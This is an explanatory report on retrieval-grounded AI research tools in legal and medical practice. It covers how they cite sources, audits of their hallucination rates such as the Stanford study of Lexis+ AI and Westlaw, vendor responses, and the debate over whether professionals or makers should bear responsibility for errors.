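# The record of retrieval-grounded AI tools in legal and medical practice

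## How AI research tools use sources, and how their answers can be wrong

AI research tools for lawyers and doctors take a question in ordinary language, search a collection of documents such as court decisions or medical journals, and write an answer that cites what the search found. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. These retrieval-grounded tools include Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's CoCounsel in law, and OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI in medicine. General-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini are not designed for a particular profession, but they can also search the web.

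The big legal publishers released their first retrieval-grounded tools in late 2023, a few months after a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and they presented retrieval as the remedy. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) quotes a February 2024 claim by an executive of Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Audits have since found many errors in these tools' answers. The publishers' claims are hard to compare with the audits, partly because people have used "hallucination" to mean different things and counted errors in different units.

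### From question to cited answer

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) explains that a language model learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word in a sentence. The model writes by repeating that prediction. It stores what it learned about law or medicine during training in billions of numerical parameters, rather than as documents it can look up.

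RAG gives a model relevant documents when a user asks a question. Johnston, in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, traces the idea to a 2020 paper by researchers at Facebook AI, who connected a model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. Magesh and colleagues compare the change to moving from a closed-book exam to an open-book exam. For example, a model asked for the date of an obscure case may produce a year that merely sounds right. RAG first retrieves the case's record from a database, so the model can take the year from there.

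*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives a useful example to follow through the process. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs wants to know whether they have 30 days to appeal. They have 60, because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure allows 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party. The 30-day limit in Rule 4(a)(1)(A) applies to ordinary civil cases.

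Before anyone asks a question, the tool's maker cuts the documents into short passages and converts each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. *RAG in clinical practice*, for instance, split a European cardiology guideline into passages of 1,000 characters, each sharing 200 with its neighbour. The overlap keeps most sentences at a boundary whole in at least one passage, but an exception a page away from its rule will still end up in a different passage.

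The tool also converts the question into an embedding and looks for the nearest passages. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists of numbers as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *From reviews to real-time*, which explains the method for dentistry, describes running a keyword search in parallel, so that exact terms such as drug names are not missed, and then merging and ranking the two sets of results. For the appeal question, both halves of Rule 4 should score well, as should many court opinions that quote either half.

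How closely a text matches a query in meaning is a poor guide to its legal authority, so legal tools apply further checks. LexisNexis' *Confidently Cited* lists five checkpoints for Lexis+ AI: matching by wording and meaning, a filter for recent material, a ranking that favours authoritative sources, a filter that brings in significant courts and cases, and a final verification of citations.

To write the answer, the tool then puts the best passages and the question into a single prompt, typically with an instruction to answer only from those texts and to cite them. Despite this instruction, the model can still draw on what it learned in training. The draft may well say 30 days if the sifting left only the 30-day rule in the prompt, or if that rule appeared most often in the training data.

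*VeriCite* (2025) distinguishes two ways of adding citations. The model can write them as it writes the answer, or a later step can match passages to the statements in a finished draft. Even a citation written along with the answer may have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes an experiment on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which researchers altered the model's internal signals to find the components that determine whether a citation appears. Whether one appeared depended heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the answer and the passage mention the same name. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports an earlier measurement in which, for up to 57% of citations in RAG answers, the model had answered from its training and then cited a document that matched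 on the surface. Neither finding comes from a commercial legal or medical tool, and a citation added afterward can still give a lawyer what they need, a source that supports the sentence. But the findings do mean that a citation in a RAG answer is weak evidence that anything in the answer came from the source.

Some tools then filter the draft. LawNext's *LexisNexis Unveils the Next Generation of Its Protégé General AI* (2025) describes a component that finds anything resembling a legal citation, then verifies and links it through Shepard's, the LexisNexis service that tracks whether later courts have upheld or rejected a decision. Filtering can also hide errors. In Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, as it stood in May 2024, Magesh and colleagues repeatedly found statements that rested on overruled cases and had no citation. They could only infer the reason from the outside, but they suspected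 that the tool added citations in a second pass and withheld any case with a red flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's counterpart to Shepard's. The erroneous statement would then stay in the answer without the flag that could have warned the reader.

Newer products repeat this process several times. According to Thomson Reuters' *What is Deep Research?*, the research function in CoCounsel Legal first plans how to answer the question, then searches repeatedly, adding to its findings as it goes.

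### What the tools search

Collections described as "trusted" differ considerably. Magesh and colleagues examined three legal products in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI had access to the whole LexisNexis repository of cases, codes, agency decisions, treatises and practice guides. Thomson Reuters' AI-Assisted Research searched Westlaw's cases, statutes and regulations, along with headnotes by Westlaw's editors. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searched only Practical Law, a library of about 90,000 articles and other resources that the company's lawyers write and maintain.

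The tools have since begun to use a wider range of sources. LexisNexis renamed Lexis+ AI in February 2026, and LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé* lists web pages, news and a firm's own files as sources, alongside the publisher's primary law and commentary. In Protégé General AI, users can draw on any combination of LexisNexis material, the web and their own documents. CoCounsel's Deep Research uses Westlaw, Practical Law and Reuters News, according to Thomson Reuters' *What true deep research looks like*. Depending on a setting, an answer from Lexis may therefore rest on a Supreme Court opinion or on a web page that no legal editor has seen.

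The two clinical tools differ even more. UpToDate Expert AI draws solely on UpToDate, a reference work in which physicians have weighed the studies and written recommendations on about 10,000 topics, as Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model* explains. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes a far larger pool of research papers, clinical guidelines, regulatory documents and reference materials. UpToDate's human editors have mostly reconciled conflicting trials before the model starts, while OpenEvidence leaves more of that work to the search and the model.

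### Kinds of wrong answer

Magesh and colleagues judge an answer by whether it is true and whether its citations support it. They illustrate the possible ratings with hypothetical replies to the question "Does the Constitution protect a right to same sex marriage?"

| Label | Meaning | Example reply | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and grounded | True, and the key claims cite law that supports them | Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) | Accurate |
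| Correct but misgrounded | True, but the cited source does not support the claim or does not apply | Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) | Hallucination |
| Correct but ungrounded | True, but the key claims carry no citation | Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| Incorrect | Contains a false statement | No such right exists | Hallucination |
| Refusal | Gives no answer, or one that misses the question | An apology and a request to try another question | Incomplete |

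Some choices in this scheme affect the totals. One false detail makes the whole answer incorrect, but a true answer that covers only part of the question counts as correct. The *Miranda* reply counts as a hallucination even though its conclusion is right, because *Miranda* concerns police questioning and a lawyer who relied on it would have no support for that conclusion. The reply with no citation does not count as a hallucination because it contains no false claim about a source, but the lawyer must still find the authority, which the tool was supposed to do.

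Computer scientists call an answer "grounded" if it sticks to the text the search returned, regardless of that text's quality. Magesh and colleagues also require that the text be the governing law. In one of their examples, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law by describing *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It drew its description from *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that remains good law. That answer could pass a test of whether it matches the retrieved text, but a court would not accept it.

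Taranukhin and Shwartz divide the legal requirement more finely. A source must exist, support the claim, apply to the jurisdiction and situation, be current, and have the legal standing that the answer gives it (an answer can't present a dissent as a holding). The 30-day answer to the veterans' affairs question cites a real, current rule on appeal deadlines, but it fails because that rule doesn't apply to the case in question.

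### Judge Wilgarten

*Hallucination-Free?* describes a trick question that researchers put to the version of Lexis+ AI they evaluated in spring 2024. They asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, gave a LexisNexis citation number, and said the case was decided in the Eastern District of Virginia on January 11, 2010. It added that the plaintiff had appealed a decision of Judge Ellis without properly pursuing the appeal.

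*Luther v. Locke* is a real case and the citation leads to it, but almost everything that connects it to the question is false. Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, and Judge Ellis had made an earlier decision in the matter. The opinion is not notable either, since it is unpublished and only one decision outside the case's own history has cited it. The reply also undercuts itself, because its second sentence points to Ellis as the judge.

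Magesh and colleagues think the search retrieved the order because its wording resembled the judge's name in the question. The order is about 900 words long and uses the word "judge" nine times, and the plaintiff's name was William Luther, so its embedding was probably close to that of "Judge Luther A. Wilgarten". The model then wrote as if the order answered the question. None of the five checkpoints that LexisNexis describes would test whether the judge in the question exists. The last checkpoint verifies citations, but this citation was genuine.

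So the answer would pass an existence check (whether the cited source is real) but fail a support check (whether the source says what the answer claims and still applies). LexisNexis worded its promise to match the easier test. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen, a LexisNexis vice president, writes that "our promise is not perfection", that the guarantee covers linked citations, and that users should check unlinked ones themselves. The Wilgarten answer meets those terms. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would meet them too. They also mention a user's report from 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025, which would break even this narrow promise.

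The makers' definitions of "hallucination" have also varied. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to reserve the term for cases and statutes that do not exist, while another applied it to answers that sound plausible but are completely false. Wellen (2025), in *No Surprises*, uses it for a fabricated citation, case or fact. A buyer who reads "hallucination-free" as "true" expects more than the LexisNexis guarantee offers.

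### Counting errors

An error rate also depends on whether it is calculated per citation or per answer. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, put 150 prompts to OpenEvidence and examined all 4,979 citations it returned, about 33 per answer. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Those three errors affect 0.06% of citations, or 2% of answers if each was in a different answer. Neither figure measures whether the references supported the medical claims, which the study did not test.

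The gap between the error rate per claim and the error rate per answer grows as answers get longer. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims has about an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and an answer with 20 claims has about a 33% chance. To reduce that 33% to 5%, the tool could get only about one claim in 390 wrong.

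Treating errors as independent is a simplification. One bad source can make several claims in the same answer wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer answers. If the claims in each answer were always either all right or all wrong, 2% of answers would be wrong, regardless of length. If no 10-claim answer ever contained more than one error, 20% of them would be wrong. Real tools presumably fall somewhere in between.

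Magesh and colleagues counted errors per answer, but the tools they tested gave answers of different lengths. Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words, Lexis+ AI 219 and Ask Practical Law AI 175, so Westlaw's had more chances to go wrong in each answer. Counting errors per claim corrects for length but requires deciding what a claim is. Taranukhin and Shwartz would count only consequential claims, meaning statements whose truth or falsity could plausibly change what the user does, such as one giving a filing deadline.

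A tool's error rate also depends on whether it includes questions the tool refused to answer. A tool that declines 50 of 100 questions and gets 10 of the other 50 wrong has an error rate of 10% per question asked and 20% per question answered.

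## Five views of what went wrong and who should fix it

Almost everyone accepts that the tools make mistakes and that a professional should check their answers. They disagree about how much the mistakes matter and who should do more about them. Makers say that real, linked sources make errors easy to catch, while independent auditors say the makers promised more than they could show. Some medical researchers doubt that specialist tools perform better than general-purpose models at all. Courts hold the professional responsible whatever the tool, and a few scholars want the makers held responsible too. Some people hold more than one of these views.

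### How the makers' promise narrowed

Early promises about these tools were broad. Casetext, the start-up behind CoCounsel, wrote in 2023 that its product "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate,'" because its controls required it to answer from reliable sources "or not to answer at all". Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext that year, said of Westlaw's research tool, "We avoid [hallucinations] by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Magesh and colleagues, who collected these statements, found that neither company had offered clear evidence for them.

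LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023. It promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" in the headline and opening paragraph of its announcement, but in a later paragraph it made the weaker claim that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content".

The best-known claim, that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero", came from Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, on a podcast in February 2024. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Dahn had been complaining that general-purpose models invent cases and statutes, and that he went on to say that with retrieval "we don't see very often a made-up case name". So he was talking about fabricated citations, and he hedged even about those, but the phrase "nearly zero" spread more widely than the qualification that followed it.

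LexisNexis qualified its promise in the spring of 2024, when Wellen wrote that the promise was "not perfection" and covered only linked citations. Her post still advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), published that June, contains nearly the same sentence with "100% authority-backed" instead, but still uses "hallucination-free" elsewhere on the page.

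Two months later Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, proposed replacing the word "hallucination" with "errors", because customers worry at least as much about real cases that are "still incorrect for the question". This brought him close to the auditors' broad definition. He also predicted that no product would be free of errors, and wrote that lawyers would have to check every answer even if the error rate were only 1%.

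The marketing language has since changed. Ju's Thomson Reuters buyer's guide, *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, describes CoCounsel Legal as "Fiduciary-Grade AI". A fiduciary is legally bound to act in another's interest. But the guide also says that "every lawyer has an ethical duty to validate AI-generated research output", so the legal duty remains with the lawyer.

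In medicine, OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, blamed the medical blunders of early chatbots on the health blogs in their training data. He was speaking in *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, a 2025 podcast from Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. OpenEvidence trained its models on peer-reviewed literature and official material and kept them off the public internet, so in his view they could never repeat anything worse. He considered this more than half of the solution, and the rest was letting doctors open and read the references. This is a good answer to bad sources, but it does not address a model that misreads a good one, as Lexis+ AI did with *Luther v. Locke*.

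### The makers' defence

Dahn makes the fullest case for selling a tool its maker knows is imperfect. He argues that a wrong reference attached to a right answer does little harm, because the lawyer will notice the mistake on opening the case. He says a wrong statement inside a mostly right answer also tends to be noticeable. The answer may state the law one way for four paragraphs, contradict that in the fifth, then return to the first position, which prompts the reader to check the primary sources. Dahn worries more about answers that are wrong throughout, because the cited sources may not reveal the error, but he calls them "quite rare in our testing".

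Dahn compares the tools to treatises, which also miss nuances and fall out of date, even when they are beautifully written. Nobody tells lawyers to stop reading treatises, because lawyers use them to get started and then read the law itself. Before the launch, Thomson Reuters asked attorneys whether it should wait until the tool was perfect, and most replied, "I want this now." They expected to verify the answers anyway, and they thought the overview, the side issues they might have missed and the quicker route to the right cases were worth an occasional error. The New York lawyer who cited cases invented by ChatGPT had not read any of the cases he cited. Dahn thinks many valuable research tools would count as useless if makers had to design for that kind of user.

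The defence is reasonable for a lawyer who opens and reads the cases, but much weaker for one who checks only that the link works.

The legal publishers also objected to how critics had tested their tools. Magesh and colleagues' first results, released in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis' chief product officer, told LawNext that the researchers had never contacted the company and had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination". He said they had tested the tool before a late-April upgrade that addressed many of the faults. He also rejected the idea that RAG systems are much alike, saying LexisNexis adds its own services to work out what the user wants and validate citations.

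Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had tested the wrong product, because the company does not intend Ask Practical Law AI for research into primary law. Greg Lambert, a law firm's chief knowledge services officer, gave this complaint some support. He asked Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research one of the paper's trick questions, why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, and got the correct answer that she had not dissented.

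Thomson Reuters refused the researchers' three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, then granted access after the first results came out. About a third of the Westlaw tool's answers contained hallucinations, compared with just over a sixth for each of the other two tools.

Thomson Reuters published a reply by Dahn, reported in Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (June 2024). He wrote that the company had tested AI-Assisted Research on hundreds of real legal questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, a more senior one settled disagreements, and accuracy was about 90%. He suspected that the researchers had used "question types we very rarely or never see". He also conceded that the company could be more explicit with users about the product's limits.

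Thomson Reuters has not made the data behind that figure public, according to a blog quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). If the company's 90% accuracy figure is right, about one answer in ten contains an inaccuracy. Customers had submitted more than 1.5 million questions by August 2024, so roughly 150,000 answers would have been inaccurate at that rate. That is compatible with "nearly zero" hallucinations only if "hallucinations" means invented cases and statutes.

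Makers of clinical tools have mostly criticized the tests. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports Nadler's complaint that general-purpose models have already seen the questions and answers in public benchmarks. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the Wolters Kluwer division that owns UpToDate, objects that HealthBench, a set of health questions released by OpenAI, is scored by language models, which he says "tend to reward family resemblance".

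These objections have substance, but the makers have been less critical of tests they did well on. Kucharski recalls in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence had earlier announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. LexisNexis disputed how the Stanford audit portrayed its product, but also advertised the audit's finding that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

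### What the auditors want

Magesh and colleagues object to promises made about the tools without evidence, but they think the tools can be of considerable value "as the first step of legal research rather than the last word". They found that retrieval reduced hallucinations compared with GPT-4 without search.

They also answer Dahn's point about unusual questions. They chose hard ones deliberately, partly because lawyers most need research when the law is changing or courts disagree. They wanted to find out whether retrieval had solved hallucination, as the makers claimed, not to estimate the error rate in everyday use. Only the makers know what lawyers typically ask. A hard test is a fair way to examine a promise of "100%", but it doesn't show how often the tool will fail on a particular firm's work.

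The auditors flatly disagree with Dahn about the danger of a misgrounded answer. They call such errors "potentially more dangerous than fabricating a case outright", because they are harder to spot. A lawyer can expose an invented case by checking whether it exists, but checking whether a real case supports the answer means opening it, understanding it, judging its authority and comparing it with the answer. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an evaluation that drew the same distinction in medicine, measuring separately whether a model's links led to valid pages and whether the sources supported its statements.

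The auditors think lawyers must either verify every proposition by hand, which uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, or rely on a product whose weak points nobody has published. Dahn would reply that the tool is still worth using if the whole job, including the checking, takes less time. Neither side offers a measurement of how long careful checking takes.

Outsiders have found it hard to supply the missing evidence. LexisNexis' terms of service prohibit automated queries. Eric Oermann, who directs a health AI laboratory at NYU Langone, told Palmer that his team had to type every question into the clinical tools by hand. The ARISE network, a research group that tests clinical AI for harmful advice, had the same trouble. "Not everybody was playing ball," said Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who worked on the test. ARISE then published sample cases, its grading rubric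 and its code to show that it was not trying to trick anyone. Four makers, including OpenEvidence, later opened their systems to automated testing.

Those results do not include UpToDate Expert AI. Bonis told Palmer that he would welcome credible benchmarks but saw reason for caution. A spokesperson said the company evaluates each request for access carefully. Nadler offers access "case by case", and only if OpenEvidence can be "very vocal" about how researchers should run the test.

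Everyone says they favour benchmarks, but they disagree about who should control them. Thomson Reuters wants benchmarks "established in partnership with those working in the industry", and Dahn proposed a consortium that would include the Stanford researchers. Magesh and colleagues consider vendor-led tests a step forward but inadequate, and point out that such audits of facial recognition and hiring software missed serious problems. They would prefer professional organisations or other third parties to be in charge, as NIST, the US standards agency, is when it tests facial recognition.

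*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) was partly independent of OpenEvidence, whose tool it evaluated. OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and ran the survey, while researchers unaffiliated with the company agreed the plan and analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. The results favoured OpenEvidence. The blinding protects against some kinds of bias, but the questions OpenEvidence supplied came from its own users and may not be representative of what doctors ask elsewhere.

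### The case for general-purpose models

Oermann goes further than the auditors and doubts that the trusted collection improves the answers. He told Palmer that the makers all say retrieval from excellent content makes their tools better, "and we're like, does it really?" A tool can retrieve the wrong reference. In June 2026 his team reported in *Nature Medicine* that general-purpose models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

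Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that she was not surprised by this. Once general models are large enough to take in specialist material, she said, they "often outperform smaller bespoke models". Nadler said in 2025 that his team at OpenEvidence had early on concluded the opposite, that small models trained very heavily on medical text would beat much larger ones within medicine, even if they would "fall over very quickly" outside it.

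The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The physicians surveyed by Feng and colleagues preferred OpenEvidence to three general-purpose models, and ARISE found fewer severe errors in clinical tools than in general ones. Ghassemi herself thinks the physicians' ratings in Oermann's study favour general-purpose models because those models write more fluently. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, uses OpenEvidence for "a simple evidence lookup, like a drug dose" and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If he is right about their strengths, asking which kind of tool is better overall may not be very useful.

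In law, the two kinds of product overlap a lot. Lexis+ AI launched with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ju writes that CoCounsel Legal uses Claude among other models, and that people working in Claude can run Westlaw's Deep Research through a connector. Much of what the legal publishers sell is therefore a collection, a citator such as Shepard's or KeyCite, and a set of checks, all added to another company's model.

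Ju argues that these additions are what a lawyer needs. ChatGPT "cannot access proprietary legal databases", so it cannot consult the publishers' editorial notes or their warnings about overruled cases. Access to them is a plausible advantage, especially when the law has changed. But the guide compares features and gives no error rates, even though its checklist includes a warning to buyers not to rely on a simple feature comparison.

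### The professional's duty

Courts hold lawyers responsible for the briefs they sign, and a false quotation does the same damage whether it came from ChatGPT, Westlaw or an associate. In *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 case about a brief prepared with CoCounsel, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit said that lawyers' duties of competence and candour "apply no matter the tools attorneys use". According to LLRX, the court added that citing real authorities did not excuse the lawyer, because his briefs still contained false quotations and misleading arguments. A guarantee that every link leads to a real case would therefore not have been enough to meet the court's standard.

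This rule has several advantages. It stays the same when a product changes, judges don't have to audit software, and the duty falls on someone who knows the case and can open the source. The makers are also content with it because it matches what they already tell customers.

The bar associations ask for something more difficult, which is that lawyers understand the "benefits, risks and ethical implications" of the tools they use. That wording comes from New York's AI task force, and California's guidance is similar. Magesh and colleagues object that lawyers cannot do this without facts about particular products, which no legal AI company had given them. A lawyer without those facts can still read every cited case, but cannot judge in advance which questions the tool handles badly or whether it is worth using for them.

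Makers of clinical tools rely on professional judgment in much the same way. Nadler told Palmer that doctors' training lets them gauge the accuracy of these systems. They begin with questions whose answers they know, he said, and branch out as they gain trust. But doctors may learn little from familiar questions about how well the product handles rare cases, which Nadler describes as its main use. Jeff Tangney, chief executive of the rival company Doximity, thinks doctors care less about benchmarks than about whether a tool is "putting me and my license at risk".

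### Making the makers answer

The professional's duty protects clients and patients only if professionals catch the errors, and Kucharski describes a study that gives reason to doubt that they do. Researchers examined almost 1,500 patient visits at Kenyan primary-care clinics that used a language model to support decisions. The model's recommendations agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time. Clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for editing their notes, and when they acted on its advice, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than beneficial ones. The researchers concluded that workflows need to help clinicians tell good advice from bad. That is a job for the system's designers as well as for clinicians.

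Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote the legal audit, thinks the tools' makers should bear more of the burden of proof. "It should not be incumbent on academic researchers alone to provide transparency", he told LawNext. Ghassemi complains more broadly that AI has entered people's lives "in an unevaluated, under-regulated way".

Magesh and colleagues describe two ways the law might hold makers accountable. One is through advertising law. A company that says it avoids hallucinations without defining the word could face claims for misleading or unsubstantiated advertising, including from competitors under the Lanham Act, a federal statute. US regulators have also warned companies about exaggerated AI claims.

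The other concerns the harm an answer causes. Magesh and colleagues cite work by Wills and by van der Merwe and colleagues suggesting that developers could be liable if they negligently release AI products with known defects. Other scholars have explored product liability and defamation. The law is unsettled. The audit cites a Canadian airline found liable for its chatbot's misinformation, but the airline was using the chatbot to serve customers, so its position resembles a law firm's at least as much as a software supplier's.

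A maker can protect itself from liability for its advertising by promising less, which is roughly what LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did in 2024. This makes the advertisements more honest but does not change the answers. Liability for harmful answers would give makers a direct reason to improve them.

The best argument for giving the makers more responsibility is that they can see patterns of error that a single lawyer can't. Thomson Reuters can look across more than a million questions and fix a fault for everyone. But Dahn says error-free answers are a long way off, and the attorneys he consulted wanted the tool anyway. Heavy liability might keep a useful product from them.

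Few people on this side want to release professionals from their duty. Magesh and colleagues say that users must keep verifying answers, so they would add to the makers' responsibility without reducing the lawyer's. Some makers have already taken on part of the checking. At Doximity, specialist physicians review a subset of AI answers through a system called PeerCheck, and in July 2026 OpenEvidence introduced automated letter grades for the evidence behind its answers.

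### Where the views depend on facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a client should bear for the sake of faster research. But much of it depends on things people can measure, most obviously how often the tools err. Dahn's 90% accuracy figure and the auditors' finding of hallucinations in a third of answers refer to the same Westlaw product in roughly the same period, but they are based on different questions and different graders. Dahn's comparison with treatises is much easier to accept at the lower error rate. Both figures are from 2024, and the products have changed a good deal since.

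The right fix also depends on what causes the errors. If they come mainly from poor sources, as Nadler suggests, better sources should remove most of them. If the model often misreads good sources, a stronger model may help more than better sources, and Oermann's doubts about specialist tools become more persuasive.

Dahn also expects lawyers who open the cited case to notice that it does not fit, while the auditors expect many such errors to go unnoticed. Experiments can test this if they observe how people check citations when they are busy, as well as what they could catch by checking carefully.

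The courts rely on penalties to change behaviour. If lawyers keep filing false citations after years of sanctions, the case for acting on the products too would be stronger. It would also matter whether the makers can fix the problem. If a check reliably caught unsupported claims before the user saw them, it would be hard to defend leaving that work to lawyers and doctors. But they will have to keep reading the source if nothing else works as well, regardless of who is legally to blame.

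## How often do legal research tools get the law wrong?

In a spring 2024 audit by Magesh and colleagues, the main research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or misgrounded answers to 17% to 33% of a set of hard legal questions. Researchers still rely on that range. *Commit or Abstain?*, an October 2026 paper on missing legal authority, cites it as the rate for commercial tools, although both publishers have released new products since the audit. A 2025 benchmark gave good marks to other companies' tools, but neither publisher took part.

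### The audit of spring 2024

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly on March 22, 2024, before running the evaluation, so they could not later pick the questions that made the tools look worst.

Eighty of the questions covered general legal research, such as the four factors of fair use. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, for example whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as the year of a decision. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels, and two concerned the imaginary Judge Wilgarten.

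The researchers pasted each question by hand into a new conversation with each tool. They also asked GPT-4 (the April 2024 "turbo" version) the same questions without search, and told it to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. That instruction made its answers easier to compare with the legal tools', but may also have made GPT-4 more likely to guess.

Three members of the team graded the answers by reading the cited sources. A fourth, who had not seen their grades, then graded a sample of 48 answers from the written instructions alone and agreed with them on 41 (85.4%). Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would have occurred by chance, dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance. It was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is good for legal judgments of this kind, though a different team of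 graders could have moved a tool's score by a few points.

| Product | Dates tested | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | March 22 to April 22, 2024 | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | May 23 to 27, 2024 | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | March 22 to April 22, 2024 | 19% | 62% | about 17% |

The rows do not all add up to 100%, partly because of rounding and partly because a second round of checking changed a few grades. With 202 questions, the margin of sampling error is about 5 percentage points either way for Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate and 6 or 7 for Westlaw's, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

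All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did on the same questions. *Commit or Abstain?* also compares their rates with a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models. That figure comes from an earlier study with different questions, so the difference is a poor measure of what retrieval contributed.

The legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 partly because they answered less. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 45% for Westlaw and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI. In a similar calculation, Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters tools responded, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Only Lexis+ AI combined a low hallucination rate with a high rate of useful answers.

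Westlaw's answers were also about 60% longer than those from Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for error. If errors were spread evenly through the text, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to match Westlaw's would have raised its hallucination rate from 17% to about 26%. By this rough calculation, length would account for about half of the gap between the two products' hallucination rates.

Many of the errors were basic misreadings of real cases. Westlaw's tool stated that the Supreme Court had established a rule about loan collateral in *Robers v. United States*, when the Court had held the opposite. It also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorized camping on state land a misdemeanour. It cited *Byrd v. State*, in which the Missouri Supreme Court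 struck down that law. A lawyer who confirmed only that *Byrd* exists could have advised a client to obey a law no longer in force.

The tools also gave some very good answers. When one question relied on an outdated reading of the deadline for retaliation claims under the False Claims Act, Lexis+ AI explained the mistake and cited the amended statute.

### How hard the questions were

The questions were deliberately hard, so these percentages don't measure how often a lawyer would have encountered errors in ordinary work. A lawyer who mostly looks up settled rules would probably have seen fewer errors, though one who works on appeals might not have.

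The tools were most accurate on the strangest questions, those with a false premise, and less accurate on the kinds of research that lawyers really do. The strangest questions therefore give little support to Dahn, the Westlaw executive, who suspected that unusual questions had lowered his product's score. The marking helped on false-premise questions, because a tool got credit for a correct answer if it said it could find no relevant source. Hallucination rates were slightly higher on questions about a particular jurisdiction or a recent change, but they were also high on general research, which included questions from bar exam practice papers.

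His objection is stronger for some of the other questions. Twenty were about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, which lawyers usually look up in a citator, and sometimes both decisions were a century old. But outsiders cannot see the questions Thomson Reuters used in its own testing, from which it reported 90% accuracy.

### Which Thomson Reuters product to test

Thomson Reuters objected to the audit's first version, which covered Ask Practical Law AI because the company had refused access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a spokesperson said that Ask Practical Law AI "would understandably not perform well" at primary-law research and called the Westlaw product "the right tool for this work".

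The researchers had some reason to test Ask Practical Law AI, the tool they could get. Thomson Reuters offered it on the Westlaw platform and advertised its underlying library as a source of accurate answers in all major practice areas. At the time, the company sold AI-Assisted Research to law firms but had not opened it to universities. LexisNexis (2024) pointed out in its own marketing that law schools could not yet use it.

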